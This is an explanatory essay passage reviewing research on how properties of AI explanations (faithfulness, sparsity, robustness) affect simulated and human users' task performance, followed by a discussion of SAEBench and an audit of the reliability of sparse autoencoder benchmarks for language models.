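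Studies usually compare ready-made methods, and the best performer varies. LIME, a popular method for producing feature attributions, did best on counterfactual questions in one study but not in another, and it was unclear why. Nofshin and colleagues instead construct attributions with chosen properties, so that differences in performance can be linked to those properties.

They use three properties. Faithfulness is how well the attribution reproduces the AI's output. Complexity is the number of features with a weight other than zero, so a sparse attribution has low complexity. Robustness, which the survey of criteria called stability, is how little the explanation changes between similar cases. For an input $x$ with attribution $w$, they measure the lack of it as

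$$\max_{\|x - x'\| \le r} \frac{\|w - w'\|}{\|x - x'\|},$$

where $x'$ is any input within a distance $r$ and $w'$ is its attribution. If two nearly identical loan applicants get very different reasons, this number is large.

For each property, Nofshin and colleagues look for the most faithful attribution that has it, because an attribution made up entirely of zeros would be perfectly sparse and robust but useless. This gives four types: faithful with no other requirement, sparse, robust, and both sparse and robust. The sparse ones have two non-zero weights, and the robust ones give the same weights for every case.

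Instead of training an AI, they wrote three mathematical functions in which the properties conflict. This let them know exactly what a faithful explanation would contain. They then chose three tasks:

- forbidden features, or deciding whether the function used a feature it was not allowed to use
- counterfactual simulation, or deciding whether the output would rise or fall if one feature changed
- forward simulation, or predicting the output

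The first is close to what the bank's compliance officer does, and the second is more like what an applicant does when wondering whether paying off some debt would help.

### Simulated users and their budgets

The simulated user is a small decision tree that applies at most two tests in a row. It learns each task from ten solved examples, because a person would study about that many in one session. It also rounds numbers to one significant figure.

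In the forbidden-features task, the simulated users did best with faithful explanations. The advantage was clearest when the function gave many features small weights. The sparse attribution kept only the two largest weights, so it could show a zero for the forbidden feature even when the function had used it.

For counterfactual simulation, they did best with robust explanations of a function that combined a steady trend with rapid waves. One feature contributed

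$$5 \sin(20x) + 20x.$$

The slope of this curve can be as low as −80 at points where the wave falls steeply. At such a point, a locally faithful explanation would imply that raising $x$ lowers the output. But if $x$ rises by 15, the trend adds 300 and the wave can change the result by at most 10. The robust explanation ignores the wave and gives the slope of the trend, so it correctly implies that the output rises.

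On the faithfulness measure, though, the robust explanation had an error of 23.69 and the faithful one 3.26. The measure covered only points very close to the original input, while the task was about a distant one. Anyone who chooses faithfulness as a criterion still has to decide how far from the original input the explanation must hold.

The user's budget mattered only for forward simulation, which requires some arithmetic. The people who later did this task had to decide whether an alien was healthy. One screen gave the following measurements and weights:

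| Measurement | Value | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core temperature | 90 | −0.13 | −11.7 |
| Glow | 40 | −1 | −40 |
| Antenna length | 20 | 0.6 | 12 |
| Hearing | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |

A user with an unlimited budget adds all four products and gets 10.3, and a positive total means the alien is healthy. A user with a limited budget adds only the products with the two largest weights, glow and antenna length, and gets −28, so she wrongly concludes the alien is sick. A sparse explanation would keep only glow and hearing, whose products total 10, and both users would answer correctly.

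Across the simulations of this function, users with unlimited budgets did equally well with faithful and sparse explanations, and users with limited budgets did best with sparse ones. The setup nearly guaranteed this result, because the limited user could handle two weights and the sparse explanations had exactly two.

The budget made no difference to the other two tasks because Nofshin and colleagues limited only the user's ability to add up products, which those tasks don't require. A real auditor with little time might still overlook one small weight in a long list.

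### Checking the predictions with people

The simulations covered 18 combinations of task, function and budget. Ten showed differences between explanations, and Nofshin and colleagues chose four to test on people. They recruited 287 participants and kept the 156 who passed comprehension checks. Each person did one task with one type of explanation. They studied ten solved examples, then answered 30 questions about aliens. To imitate a limited budget, the researchers put one set of forward-simulation groups under time pressure, with a suggested time of about 13 seconds per alien.

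The abstract says the simulations predicted "user preferences", but the study measured how many questions people answered correctly. The table compares the predictions with the results.

| Task | Predicted best | All participants | Better-scoring half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden features | Faithful | Faithful beat the other three | Same |
| Counterfactual simulation | Robust | Robust beat sparse, but not the other two | Robust beat the other three |
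| Forward simulation | Faithful and sparse equally | Faithful beat only sparse and robust combined | Faithful beat both robust types |
| Forward simulation under time pressure | Sparse | No significant differences | Sparse beat faithful |

The last entry is uncertain. According to the text, sparse explanations beat faithful ones under time pressure (p < .01), but the results for all participants show no significant difference, so the claim probably refers to the better-scoring half of participants.

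The simulations predicted 17 differences between pairs of explanations. Seven were significant across all participants and 13 among the better-performing half, and none was significant in the opposite direction. The forbidden-features result is the most convincing because it held across all participants. The evidence that sparse explanations help people in a hurry is the weakest, although researchers who timed people reading rules had also expected that whatever slowed people down would cause mistakes under a time limit.

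Each group had only about ten people, so the study could easily have missed real differences. Comparing only the better half of each group can make a test report too many differences. If two groups of ten did not really differ, the top five in one would all outscore the top five in the other about 1.6% of the time, but treating each five as a complete group would give a probability of only 0.4%.

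Looking at only the better-scoring half may still be reasonable. In one of the experiments, scores clustered near 30 out of 30 and near 15, the score expected from guessing. Apparently some people worked out how to use the explanation and others didn't, and its properties can hardly affect the scores of people who don't use it.

### Was it the task or the model?

Nofshin and colleagues conclude that different tasks need different properties. But they used a different function for each task they tested on people, so the function could explain part of the result. Sparsity did much more harm with one of these functions than with another. The table shows how often each explanation implied the wrong output for the case it explained.

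| Task tested on people | Faithful explanation | Sparse explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden features | 5% | 45% |
| Forward simulation | 7% | 4% |

In the forward-simulation experiments, a sparse explanation was no less accurate than the longer one, because the function used only one measurement at a time. The faithful explanation was longer only because Nofshin and colleagues gave weights to measurements that had no effect and made those weights cancel out, as those for core temperature and antenna length nearly do in the example above. The time-pressure experiment therefore tests whether people do better without padding. A hurried loan officer might still do worse with a short explanation that omits real reasons.

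The simulations did pair every task with every function, and their results support this concern. When the function used one measurement at a time, sparse explanations also did well on the forbidden-features task. An auditor may therefore need a long explanation only if the model uses many features.

People also used the explanations in ways the decision tree did not. In the forbidden-features task, they looked for any weight other than zero, which worked better than the higher threshold the tree had learned. In the counterfactual task, some people given robust explanations stopped using them and worked out the pattern from the solved examples. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that an explanation that never changes may be easier to ignore, in which case part of the advantage of robust explanations came from people ignoring them.

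XAIsim2real is meant to save money by ruling out unpromising explanations, but the study tested only combinations in which the simulation had found a difference. If the simulation wrongly rules out an explanation, that explanation is never tested with people and nobody discovers the mistake. Including a few rejected explanations in each human study would show how often this happens.

Developers also can't yet apply the whole procedure to an ordinary AI model. The researchers mostly built their explanations from what they knew about the functions. When they instead generated random attributions and kept the best for each property, the results were too similar to compare.

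### Sparse features inside a language model

Researchers who study how AI models work internally face a similar choice of criteria. They train a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct the activity inside a language model as accurately as possible by combining a few features at a time from a list of thousands. Ideally, the list has one feature for each concept.

Researchers often judge new sparse autoencoder designs by how accurately they reconstruct a model's activations at a given level of sparsity. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes how rewarding sparsity can go wrong. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for mammals and another for pigs. A sentence about a pig should activate both. The autoencoder can activate one fewer feature by having the pig feature also carry the information about mammals, and using the mammal feature only for other mammals. The reconstruction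 is as good and the description is shorter, but someone who uses the mammal feature to find every mention of a mammal will miss the pigs.

Karvonen and colleagues evaluated more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on eight measures to find out whether the usual scores predict usefulness. One measure tests whether a single feature can identify a concept such as positive sentiment. Another tests whether changing a few features can make a model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French. A third involves removing the features for gender from a classifier that has learned to confuse gender with profession.

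A developer who chose an autoencoder by reconstruction would have passed over two designs that did best on other measures. Matryoshka, which learns broad and narrow concepts together, did best on five of the eight measures, but it ranked fifth of seven on reconstruction among autoencoders using fewer than 100 features at a time. ReLU, the oldest design, had the worst reconstruction, but it had the best overall score for identifying concepts with a single feature when it used more than 200 features at a time.

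The best level of sparsity also depended on the task. Using few features often made them easier to interpret, according to a language model's ratings. Removing the gender bias sometimes worked best with a moderate number of features, and changing one fact without disturbing others worked best with more than 400. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise, but they advise against combining the measures into one score because any weights would be arbitrary.

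### Testing the benchmark

These tasks are closer to practical uses than a reconstruction score, but they are still proxies, and no people take part. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), a SAEBench co-author, checked whether six of its measures, including a later addition, can be trusted. He concluded that researchers should stop using two of them.

One of the two is the test that removes gender bias. The other, targeted probe perturbation, checks whether removing the features for one category, such as a profession, leaves the other categories intact. When the tests removed 500 features, scores on both fell as the autoencoders received more training, as if training made them worse. Chanin also built artificial data whose true features he knew. An autoencoder with exactly the right features scored lower on bias removal than 11 of 35 trained ones, even when the test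 removed only ten features.

Matryoshka won five tests, including the two rejected ones, which leaves three. One of those three is the single-feature test, whose scores vary when researchers repeat it on the same autoencoder. Chanin estimates that two scores from single runs must differ by about 0.035 before the difference is reliable. For a version added later, with 113 datasets instead of five, the threshold is only 0.004. That version was the most reliable test he examined, but it still separated variants of the same design poorly.

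The audit also weakens the case against reconstruction scores. If reconstruction and a benchmark task rank autoencoders differently, the task may be the flawed measure. Reconstruction error was steadier than any of the tests and distinguished better between autoencoders. That doesn't make it a good measure of usefulness, because an autoencoder can reconstruct everything and still split its concepts in unhelpful ways, as in the example of the mammals and the pigs.

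Even a reliable test needs a comparison with simpler methods. Chanin cites a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues in which logistic regression identified concepts better than autoencoder features. He also cites a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which random features did as well as trained ones on several kinds of test, including concept identification and automated interpretation. A good score on those tests may therefore be weak evidence that training found the concepts the model uses.
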